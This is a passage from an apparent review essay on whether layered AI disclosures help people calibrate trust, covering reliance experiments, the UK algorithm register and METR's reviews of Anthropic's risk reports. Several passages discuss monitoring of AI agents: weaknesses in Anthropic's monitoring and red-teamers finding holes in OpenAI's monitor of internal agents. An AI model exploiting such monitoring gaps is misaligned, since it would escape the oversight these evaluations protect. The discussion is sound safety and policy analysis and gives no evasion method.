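In most of these experiments, participants never learned during the task whether the AI had been right. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who did learn this. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Players knew the agents only by nicknames and had no information about how good they were.

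In the buzzer rounds, an agent could answer on the team's behalf unless the team had muted it. The team had to decide without seeing the agent's answer, as people do when they let an AI system act for them. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have, often after the agent had lost the team points. Teams muted more in rounds on subjects where the agents were weak, such as music. A table of each agent's accuracy by subject, which a second-layer disclosure would ordinarily include, might have prevented some of the early losses.

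In the other rounds, each team chose an answer, saw two AI agents' answers with explanations and confidence percentages, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two agents with hindsight would have given 77.6%, so people and AI together did better than either could alone. This is rare, and the setting favoured it because the players were experts and the question writers had designed the questions to suit human and AI strengths differently.

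The confidence percentages helped little. When the team and the agents disagreed, following the more confident agent was about as reliable as a coin toss, probably because 90% from one agent didn't mean the same as 90% from another. An agent's agreement with the team could also be harmful. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer while the other had the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

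Explanations that cited specific clues from the question seemed to help, and teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when they saw one. In one case, an agent with 95% confidence backed the team's answer and another with 80% confidence disagreed. A player said of the second, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", and the team switched and was right. Of the 57 explanation features that Gor and colleagues compared, only grounding in evidence was among the six best predictors of both whether an answer was right and whether people chose it. Players were also drawn to explanations containing quotations, but these were a poorer guide to accuracy. The researchers didn't assign explanations at random, so the agents that cited clues may just have been better agents.

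The players improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. Users at home seldom get such prompt and reliable feedback.

### Warnings, highlighted words and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful. Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in each of two jars. They gave a first answer, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Good and bad advice were about equally common. One group saw the plain advice, and each of the others saw it with one change:

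- A standing warning: "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", followed by a reason.
- Red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability.
- A withheld answer, which gave the argument but left people to draw the conclusion themselves.

The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, any movement towards the advice counts as using it.

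| What people saw | Logic: right advice followed | Logic: wrong advice rejected | Jars: good advice used | Jars: bad advice ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| Standing warning | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

Highlighting and withholding made people reject more of the wrong advice on the logic questions, but also seemed to make them reject more of the right advice. Both effects were clearest with the jars, where withholding the answer increased each kind of rejection by about a quarter of all cases. People may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the trouble. A different weakness of highlighting is that a model can give a word a low probability because several synonyms would have worked equally well. Participants weren't told how the highlighting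 worked, and they rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right when the user and the chatbot disagree. On the logic questions, highlighting helps people choose correctly between their own answer and the advice only if the advice is right in less than about 56% of these disagreements. For withheld answers, the threshold is about 70%. Judging from Bo and colleagues' accuracy figures, the advice was right in only about 30% of the disagreements, so both changes looked better than they would with a more accurate chatbot.

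The standing warning was the only change that improved both columns for the logic questions, which would make it worthwhile at any error rate. This is surprising for the plainest form of disclosure, and the evidence is thin. The improvement was only just statistically significant, the researchers had tested three changes on two tasks, and the warning didn't significantly improve appropriate reliance on the jar task. The groups' final answers didn't differ significantly in accuracy on either task.

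Participants also saw the warning only four times in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues expect people who see the same sentence under every reply to learn to ignore it. They suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely, which would turn the standing warning into a case-level signal.

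## Different explanations for different users

Audience-specific versions assume that people understand an AI system better, or rely on it more sensibly, when its description suits them. To test this, a researcher has to give each group both its own version and another group's. Suppose the symptom checker's company tests its leaflet for parents and its data sheet for family doctors on both groups. Parents answer 70% of questions correctly with the leaflet and 40% with the sheet. Doctors answer 90% correctly with the leaflet and 80% with the sheet. Although the groups differ, both do better with the leaflet, so these results give the company no reason to keep the sheet. They would justify two versions only if doctors had done better with the sheet.

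Few researchers have made this comparison. Most of the research used to support tailoring shows either that groups want different things from an explanation or that they interpret the same explanation differently. Even so, giving each group its own version might not help either of them.

### What people ask for

Alamoudi and Solaiman (2026), in *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, recommend "layered, audience-aware explanations" for a system that would summarise patients' reviews of doctors and hospitals. Of the 60 people they surveyed, 45% preferred text combined with visuals or keywords, 27% text alone, 20% highlighted keywords and 8% graphs. About 82% said explanations would increase their trust. But the respondents were rating a proposal, and 70% claimed intermediate or advanced knowledge of AI, so the survey is a poor guide to what most patients want, let alone what would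 help them.

Professionals also say they want explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust. Preferences like these can shape real disclosures. The two tiers of the British register, for example, came out of a public deliberation. But people's preferences don't predict what they will learn from the version they asked for.

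Research on model cards has a similar limitation. A model card is a short, standard document that describes an AI model, its intended uses and its test results. People interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) thought the usual format suited engineers. One compared it to "a summary of an academic paper", and another wondered how many people would read it all "when they're actually on the job". These comments suggest that lay readers need something else, but don't show what that is.

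AI facts labels imitate the nutrition labels on food. Patients who discussed them for *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* wanted to know a tool's accuracy, its limitations and whether regulators had approved it. Some expected their clinician to explain the label, in which case the patients' version would be only as useful as the clinician's understanding. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* compared label designs partly by asking people which device they would trust more, a measure that could favour a label that leaves out a device's weaknesses.

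The outcome measures in research on clinicians are not much better. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, gave 420 American physicians either more or less information about a decision-support tool in imaginary cases. They measured the physicians' confidence and the tool's perceived effectiveness, neither of which shows whether the physicians relied on the tool appropriately.

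One experiment did measure performance, and its results favour a single short version for everyone. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested a card summarising an AI system's data, accuracy, benefits and risks, with a code that linked to the full report. The participants were 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary people. Each wrote one email using the card and another, about a different system, using the full report. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee on whether to adopt the system, while ordinary people wrote to the organisation that had installed it. Participants wrote better emails in less time with the card. However, a well-argued email can still reach the wrong conclusion, and the experiment did not compare the card with versions written for each group, which might have done better. Even so, anyone proposing three versions should first show that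 they work better than a single good one.

### How people with and without AI training read the same explanation

*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 53 online workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots moved identically, but each commented on its moves differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced each move ("I will move right"), and the third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of the future reward from each possible move. The numbers showed which move the robot rated highest, but not why.

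Participants then ranked the robots on measures such as intelligence and how much confidence they inspired. Overall, both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons, but they disagreed about the other two. The students thought the robot with the numbers was more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, even though they found it harder to understand. Many took the mathematics as a sign of a sound method and thought they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot. The students had already taken exams on the type of learning that produced the numbers, but few of them worked out what the numbers meant.

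Some of the online workers were impressed for the opposite reason. One wrote of NR, the robot with the numbers, "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had "unwarranted faith in numbers". This is too strong for the online workers as a group, who rated the two robots about equally intelligent but had less confidence in the one with the numbers. The students' judgment is easier to fault, because all three robots performed equally well and the numbers did not make any of them more intelligent. By the same reasoning, though, neither group had good grounds for being more confident in the robot that gave reasons.

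Designers of tiered disclosures usually put the numbers in the specialists' version, assuming that specialists can interpret them. This experiment gives some reason to doubt that training is enough to prevent misreading. It doesn't show that auditors misread technical reports, since the participants were students, the numbers had no labels and nobody had to act on them. Auditors can also ask questions and rerun tests. Still, the specialists' version should state what readers can't infer from its figures, as Ehsan and colleagues recommend for explanations generally.

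Training also affects how people read a clearly labelled figure. Ehsan and colleagues describe fieldwork in which business analysts treated an AI system's accuracy score as an overall grade, while data scientists thought about the types of error behind it. A hospital manager might be satisfied to hear that the symptom checker is right 90% of the time, but a data scientist would ask how many of the errors kept a sick child at home and how many sent a healthy one to hospital. Parents need that answer as much as the data scientist does. The company could give everyone both error rates without writing separate versions.

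### A plain-language layer for everyone

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether a written explanation helps people read the technical charts that specialists use to examine AI models. Their 128 participants saw seven charts, on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards, once on their own and once with an explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the AI worked and that they trusted its prediction.

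Average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the explanations, and average trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The gain in understanding was similar across education levels, while trust rose more among more educated participants. Both gains were larger for people who seldom used such charts. But about 89% of participants had a bachelor's or master's degree, and the researchers had excluded people with doctorates, so the range of education was narrow.

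Everyone in the experiment received the same text, which the language model had to write for "non-technical users, engineers, and decision-makers" at once. Some users gained more than others, and designers sometimes cite results like this to support tailoring. If anything, the experiment suggests that one plain layer can serve readers with different amounts of education.

The ratings can't show whether trust became better calibrated, because the researchers did not compare trust with the accuracy of the predictions. People may also have overestimated how much they understood. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites evidence that people can misinterpret even explanations that are very easy to follow. Participants in the chart experiment spent only about 5% longer on the pages with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the text, or it may have helped them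 understand the chart faster.

Truss and colleagues present statistical evidence that trust rose because perceived understanding rose. But the same people gave both ratings together, and the explanations could also have raised trust in another way. The researchers told the language model to end by describing how the chart helps real users, and to include any improvements in accuracy from the original studies. The text about circuit boards therefore reported that charts like this one had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Someone could trust the prediction more because of that figure without understanding the chart.

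Better understanding can also lower trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that comprehension and trust moved in opposite directions when people saw visual explanations of biased models that assessed loan applicants. In the chart experiment, average trust rose in all seven scenarios. That may have been appropriate, but a company testing an explanation should include a model that deserves less trust and check that trust in it falls. Truss and colleagues recommend testing comprehension, error detection and reliance before using such explanations where the stakes are high.

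### Matched and mismatched versions

Testing whether it helps to match explanations to readers requires versions that suit different readers, and language models don't reliably produce them. For *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4 answered 400 "why" questions at three educational levels. People acting as teachers often assigned an answer to a different level from the one intended. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), software adapted explanations of automated plans for AI experts, domain experts or non-experts. In a construction example, about 50% of responses identified the intended reader correctly, but this fell to 37% for explanations meant for non-experts, not much better than guessing among three groups.

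Understanding tended to rise after the software adapted an explanation. However, the comparison was with the original explanation, not with one adapted for somebody else, so the adapted version may just have been clearer in general.

*Speaking the Right Language* (2025) looked at real conversations with a chatbot. People engaged more when it replied at about their own level of expertise, but they seemed more satisfied with expert replies, even though the chatbot's expertise usually exceeded theirs. This is weak evidence either way because the study was observational, used GPT-4 to estimate expertise, and relied on predicted satisfaction scores. More satisfied or engaged users also wouldn't necessarily have been better at spotting wrong answers.

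*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, the experiment with engineering-entrance problems, comes closest to a proper test. Participants who already knew the answer to a problem judged the AI most accurately when they saw its solution with no explanation. Those who could not solve the problem did much better with the AI's reasoning, a summary of it, or arguments for and against the answer. So the best version depended on the reader, and the study measured accuracy, not satisfaction. But the study was already too small to rank the explanations, and dividing its judgments by how well people knew the problem leaves even smaller groups.

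That experiment also suggests that job titles are a crude basis for tailoring explanations, since the same person could know the answer to one question but not the next. A family doctor might need no explanation of the symptom checker's advice about a sore throat, but a lot of help with its advice about a rare rash.

### Adapting to the user's current trust

*Adjust for Trust* adapts explanations to the moment rather than to a group of users. Laypeople answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, 30 problems each. For each problem, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, answered again and learned the right answer. Then they rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

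Trust affected the doctors' decisions. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher. This is further evidence that specialist knowledge doesn't prevent misplaced reliance.

The researchers had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. In three settings with a simulated AI, the supporting reasons reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13–31%, and the counter-arguments reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10–23%. The opposite error did not rise by as much in either case, so the supporting reasons did not simply make people accept more of the AI's mistakes.

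The researchers then combined both remedies in an experiment with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and science questions. There were 30 people in each group, and the first two rows of the table cover only problems on which the person and the AI initially disagreed:

| User's trust | Outcome | Same advice for everyone | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Right advice rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
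| Above 8 | Wrong advice accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

In the experiments with the simulated AI, adapting the explanations generally worked better than showing them every time. Always showing supporting reasons made doctors' final diagnoses less accurate, perhaps because the doctors saw so many arguments for wrong answers that they stopped believing any. This is better evidence for tailoring than most studies offer, but explanations may also get more attention when they are rare. A comparison group that saw the same number of explanations at random moments would have helped separate the effect of good timing from that of rarity.

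A pause also helped when people's trust was high. Making them wait ten seconds before their final decision reduced over-reliance, even though it gave them no new information. When trust was low, a ten-second message claiming that the AI was thinking did not help.

With Llama, part of the benefit may have come from whether a counter-argument appeared at all. The model attempted each question ten times and could give a counter-argument only if at least one attempt had reached the other answer. Users who saw a counter-argument therefore had some reason to think the model's answer was less certain than answers without one.

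This method would be difficult to use outside the laboratory. Participants learned the right answer after every problem and reported their trust each time, and few users would put up with that. The researchers tried five ways of inferring trust from what had happened so far. The best correlated at only about 0.5 with participants' ratings, and none was good at detecting very high or very low trust.

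A company would also be tempted to adopt only the half of the method that gives doubtful users supporting reasons, because these encourage them to keep using the product, while counter-arguments may drive enthusiastic users away. The researchers warn against using such a system to manipulate people and recommend telling users that the AI is tracking their trust.

### Keeping separate versions consistent

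Several frameworks for explaining AI behaviour to different audiences remain proposals. Bello and colleagues suggest three levels of explanation: one that stays faithful to the model, one that draws on human experts, and one in plain language for the public. They illustrate the levels with case studies but do not test whether each audience does better with its own level. Zhu and colleagues' proposal is also untested, but it does address what happens when the versions for different audiences diverge.

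Suppose an update lowers the symptom checker's accuracy for small children from 70% to 62%, and the company corrects the regulator's file but forgets the parents' leaflet. In Zhu and colleagues' design, a change to the shared record triggers a review of every version that depends on it. The company has to maintain the links between the record and those versions, and Zhu and colleagues concede that a single version may be enough when readers have similar needs.

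Shared evidence helps less when one version leaves out something that another includes. The leaflet could give only the overall accuracy while the regulator's file gives the figure for small children, even if both link to the same tests. A parent could follow the link and find the missing figure, but the experiments on layered notices suggest that few would. The link is more likely to protect parents indirectly, if a journalist or a patients' group has access to both versions, compares them and publicises the omission. Zhu and colleagues accept that privacy will sometimes prevent readers from inspecting the evidence, and say that each version should then disclose this limit.

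Versions can also agree with one another and all be wrong. If the company never tested the app on children with chronic illnesses, every version will contain figures that don't apply to them. Zhu and colleagues warn that a shared account can become the authorised interpretation, and suggest that adversarial scrutiny may need independent accounts.

Language models could make it harder to keep explanations consistent, because they can write a new version for every reader on request, with nobody checking it first. Truss and colleagues point out that a chart may misrepresent the AI system it describes, and a language model may then misdescribe the chart. A reader could find both mistakes by following a link to the evidence, but this would be hard for a parent who asked for a simple explanation.

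## Tiered disclosures in public use

Experiments show how people read a disclosure when asked to. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) studied what people do unprompted by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. As mentioned earlier, only one or two in every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

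Making the documents easier to find doesn't seem to help much. In NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print*, Marotta-Wurgler reports that displaying contracts more prominently did not significantly increase readership, and calls disclosure in this setting "great in theory but a complete failure in practice". The label "5 min read" doubled the opening rate in the British experiment described earlier, but those participants earned money for correct answers.

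Companies can also show people the whole text without requiring a click. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* describes log data from about 2,500 people who saw a licence agreement while installing software. They spent a median of six seconds on that screen, although the analyst estimated that reading the agreement would take at least two minutes. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 25 words in six seconds, which is enough for the symptom checker's opening line but not for the one-page summary with the 70% figure.

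People may care more about the reliability of a health app than about a software licence, so these rates could understate how often people would open AI disclosures. The nearest comparable figure comes from Google pages with an AI Overview, where 1% of visits led to a click on a cited source. That is five to ten times the rate for licences, but almost everybody still stayed on the first layer.

### Can a few readers protect the rest?

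Bakos and colleagues wanted to test the argument that low readership is harmless because, in a competitive market, a small number of buyers who care about the terms is enough to stop sellers from offering bad ones. The 2009 version of *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* calls this the "informed minority" hypothesis.

An invented example shows how many readers this might take. A seller makes £50 profit on each customer and could earn another 50p from each by adding an unfair term. If every customer who reads the licence goes elsewhere, adding the term is profitable as long as fewer than about 1% read it. If one or two in a thousand read it, the seller loses an average of 5p to 10p per customer because readers leave, and gains an average of nearly 50p per customer from the rest.

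The best remaining argument for the deeper layers of a tiered disclosure is that a journalist, regulator or consumer group may read them and tell thousands of other people. But those people still have to hear the news and act on it. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, says disclosure works only if it leads more people to read the contract and reading affects their decisions. If disclosure doesn't lead more people to read, a specialist can read on their behalf, but this doesn't help if the information has no effect on what they decide.

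### The British register of algorithms

The British government built its register of algorithms around two tiers from the start. In 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, and the research firm BritainThinks asked members of the public what they would want to know about algorithms in public services. This deliberation led to a recommendation for a short tier for everyone and a detailed one for those who wanted more. The government published the first version of its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard that November.

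Tier 1 of a record is a brief, plain-language account of what the tool does and why the public body uses it. Tier 2 covers who is responsible for the tool, how it contributes to decisions, what part people play in those decisions, which model and data it uses, and what risks the body has identified. Both tiers are public, so a reader who is suspicious of the first can read the second.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard was voluntary until February 2024, when the government announced that central departments would have to follow it. The gradual rollout began in March 2024, with each organisation listing its algorithmic tools and then publishing records for those in scope (UK government, 2025). The mandatory rules cover tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal directly with the public. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard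 (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (UK government, 2024) also sets out how departments should handle sensitive information. Government guidance on completing records lets them withhold details that could endanger people, hinder law enforcement, damage commercial interests or help people game the system.

After the announcement, Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, still needed her team to draw up a plan for persuading them one step at a time to publish records. She told the Open Government Partnership that "just because something is agreed in a meeting doesn't mean teams will immediately submit". By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the tools covered by the rules that they had identified by March of that year.

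Tesseract Academy counts 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two per body. Most of these bodies may use very few algorithms that affect the public, or they may not have recorded them all. A reader can't tell which from the register, because it gives no sign of unrecorded tools. Tesseract Academy has also combined the records into a single dataset, because patterns across government are hard to see in separate records. Only a specialist is likely to do this work, and it depends on Tier 2 being public.

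There seem to be no published figures on how many people open a record, how many continue to Tier 2, or whether either tier changes anyone's trust. The Government Digital Service lists a March 2026 evaluation of how well the records increase public understanding and trust, but gives no results. It says it did the evaluation by analysing the published records. This can show whether a record is clear and complete, but not whether anybody read it or what they believed afterwards. The government could easily get the opening rates from its website logs.

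Even a widely read record might have little effect on appropriate reliance, because the people affected by these tools often don't use them. When an algorithm flags someone's benefit claim for investigation, an official, not the claimant, decides whether to accept the algorithm's advice. A record might help the claimant challenge the decision, or might alert a charity to a pattern of mistakes. Those are good reasons to publish it, but they concern accountability rather than calibrated trust. The symptom checker is more like the minority of public tools, such as chatbots, that answer the public directly.

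Australia has a similar requirement but has had more trouble with the first step, getting people to notice that a disclosure exists. Many federal bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers led from the University of Sydney found that many bodies' statements were hard to find or contained little meaningful information, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). A central register like the British one at least gives readers a single place to look.

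### What AI developers publish and what they hold back

The companies that build the most advanced AI models publish long reports on what those models can do and what harm they might cause. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much these companies disclose. The average score in 2025 was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though some of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and the set of companies. The index scores what companies publish, so a company could score well even if nobody read its documents.

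Selected outsiders often receive a fuller version of the public reports. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has shared such versions with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR's reviewers saw material that the public did not, so their reviews offer a rare chance to check whether that material would have changed a reader's mind.

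Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

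Even a careful specialist who had only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since details of what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it, but the reason doesn't change the effect on readers.

Another review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report, published in August 2026, said that AI had made the research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described this as more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and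 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean that the true figure was well below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The short first layer was accurate but hid how close the call was, much as a 90% accuracy figure can hide a 70% one.

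Reviewers can sometimes get the public layer corrected. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published its original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, and said it expected the public report to change accordingly. Anyone who read the report after such a correction would benefit from the review, even if they had never heard of METR.

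### A verdict without its evidence

In November 2026, METR published a much closer study of the same question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

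METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The redacted items included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing the research down.

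Readers did get an analysis of benchmark scores, which put the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. The team's judgment that the rate had roughly doubled therefore drew partly on evidence that readers cannot examine. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

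Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted by Brinsa, he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If so, the redactions may have helped safety as well as Anthropic, but outsiders can't judge how much without seeing the details.

In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against relying on verdicts of this kind. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Methods for measuring the risk that people will lose control of AI are not yet settled, so an evaluator can't check figures against a standard as an accountant does. Cotra thinks outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators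 publish their evidence and methods, other people can also find out which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. In an earlier investigation, METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Redaction has not always been so extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) described what Anthropic was removing from the public version of that report. Readers can tell from such statements how much of the conclusion they are taking on trust, even though the evidence is still missing.

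### The terms of access

An evaluator's formal rights are a poor guide to how much the public will learn. The table compares METR's three publications about Anthropic from October and November 2026:

| Publication | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October review, on misalignment | The private risk report only | Veto publication or redact any part | Nothing |
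| November review, on automated research | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | The review describes any important redactions |
| November assessment, on the pace of research | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most formal control over the October review, since it could have stopped publication altogether, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company's comments led to only minor changes and did not affect their conclusions. METR saw far more in the closer November assessment, but the public saw much less of what mattered, partly because a study of how quickly a company is improving its models contains more trade secrets than a review of one report.

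Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information would help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. The company says evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally.

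METR meets much of that description. Bot Mutiny notes that METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, and METR says it has raised commitments of about $71 million from elsewhere. Financial independence doesn't remove every source of pressure, though. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also points out that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

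OpenAI has also let outside evaluators test the system that monitors its internal AI agents. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system. They found several new ones. Bot Mutiny's summary adds that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting the live system, but METR had not verified this. Readers therefore still have to rely on OpenAI's own account to judge whether the system is now safe.

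### Different duties to different audiences in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires some disclosures to differ by audience. Since August 2025, companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give other information to businesses that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training data.

Since August 2026, companies have also had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The father would learn from this first layer only that a machine is answering him, not when to believe it.

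The Act's most useful duty for calibrating trust requires makers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them instructions stating how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. A hospital that bought a high-risk symptom checker should learn the 70% figure for small children. The Act doesn't specifically require the hospital to tell parents, so they would benefit only if its staff acted on the figure. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the makers' duty until at least December 2027.

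### What intermediaries would have to do

Supporters of tiering can argue that few users will read the deeper layers, but that specialists such as hospital staff, journalists and evaluators will read them and pass on a judgment that users can apply. Most people decide whether a bridge or a medicine is safe this way, and it requires much less of the father than six steps of reading and reasoning.

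The judgment is useful only if the specialist would have noticed a problem. Suppose that one in ten health apps is dangerous and that an auditor approves 95% of the safe ones. If the auditor catches 90% of the dangerous apps, only about 1% of the apps that pass will be dangerous. If the auditor catches 30%, the figure is nearly 8%. The father sees the same seal of approval in both cases, although the second risk is little better than the 10% he would face with no audit.

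He would need to know the auditor's record to judge how much to trust the seal, and no such record exists for the most serious risks from AI. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Redaction makes repetition harder because others can't redo an analysis of figures they haven't seen.

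The judgment must also reach the user intact, and news reports of Anthropic's new terms suggest how much coverage can change it. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, said in the French headline that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. EconoTimes said in its opening sentence that Anthropic would keep the authority to require redactions. Both statements are correct, because the company cannot veto METR's reports but can have some sensitive material removed. A reader who saw only the French headline would probably give the evaluators' published conclusions more weight than one who read only the EconoTimes article.

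Evaluators may also assess something other than what users want to know. METR's reviews of Anthropic cover catastrophes and the pace of research, not whether Claude's advice about a child's fever is reliable. A parent who took "low risk" to mean "usually right" would be badly mistaken. Users would need other intermediaries to judge such advice, such as a medical regulator that tests chatbots' health advice and publishes error rates by age. Even then they would get only system-level information.

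Intermediaries can do more for users by changing the product. A regulator that reads the eighty-page report on the symptom checker could require the checker to refer every child under two with a high fever to a doctor. The father's child would then be safer even if he had read nothing and never heard of the regulator, though his trust might be no better calibrated.

Some evidence supports the early part of this chain. METR read the private material, noticed things that public readers could not, and published criticism of the company that had given it access. There is hardly any evidence for the last part. Nobody seems to have measured whether Claude users heard about these reviews, whether their trust changed, or whether they became better at deciding which answers to accept.
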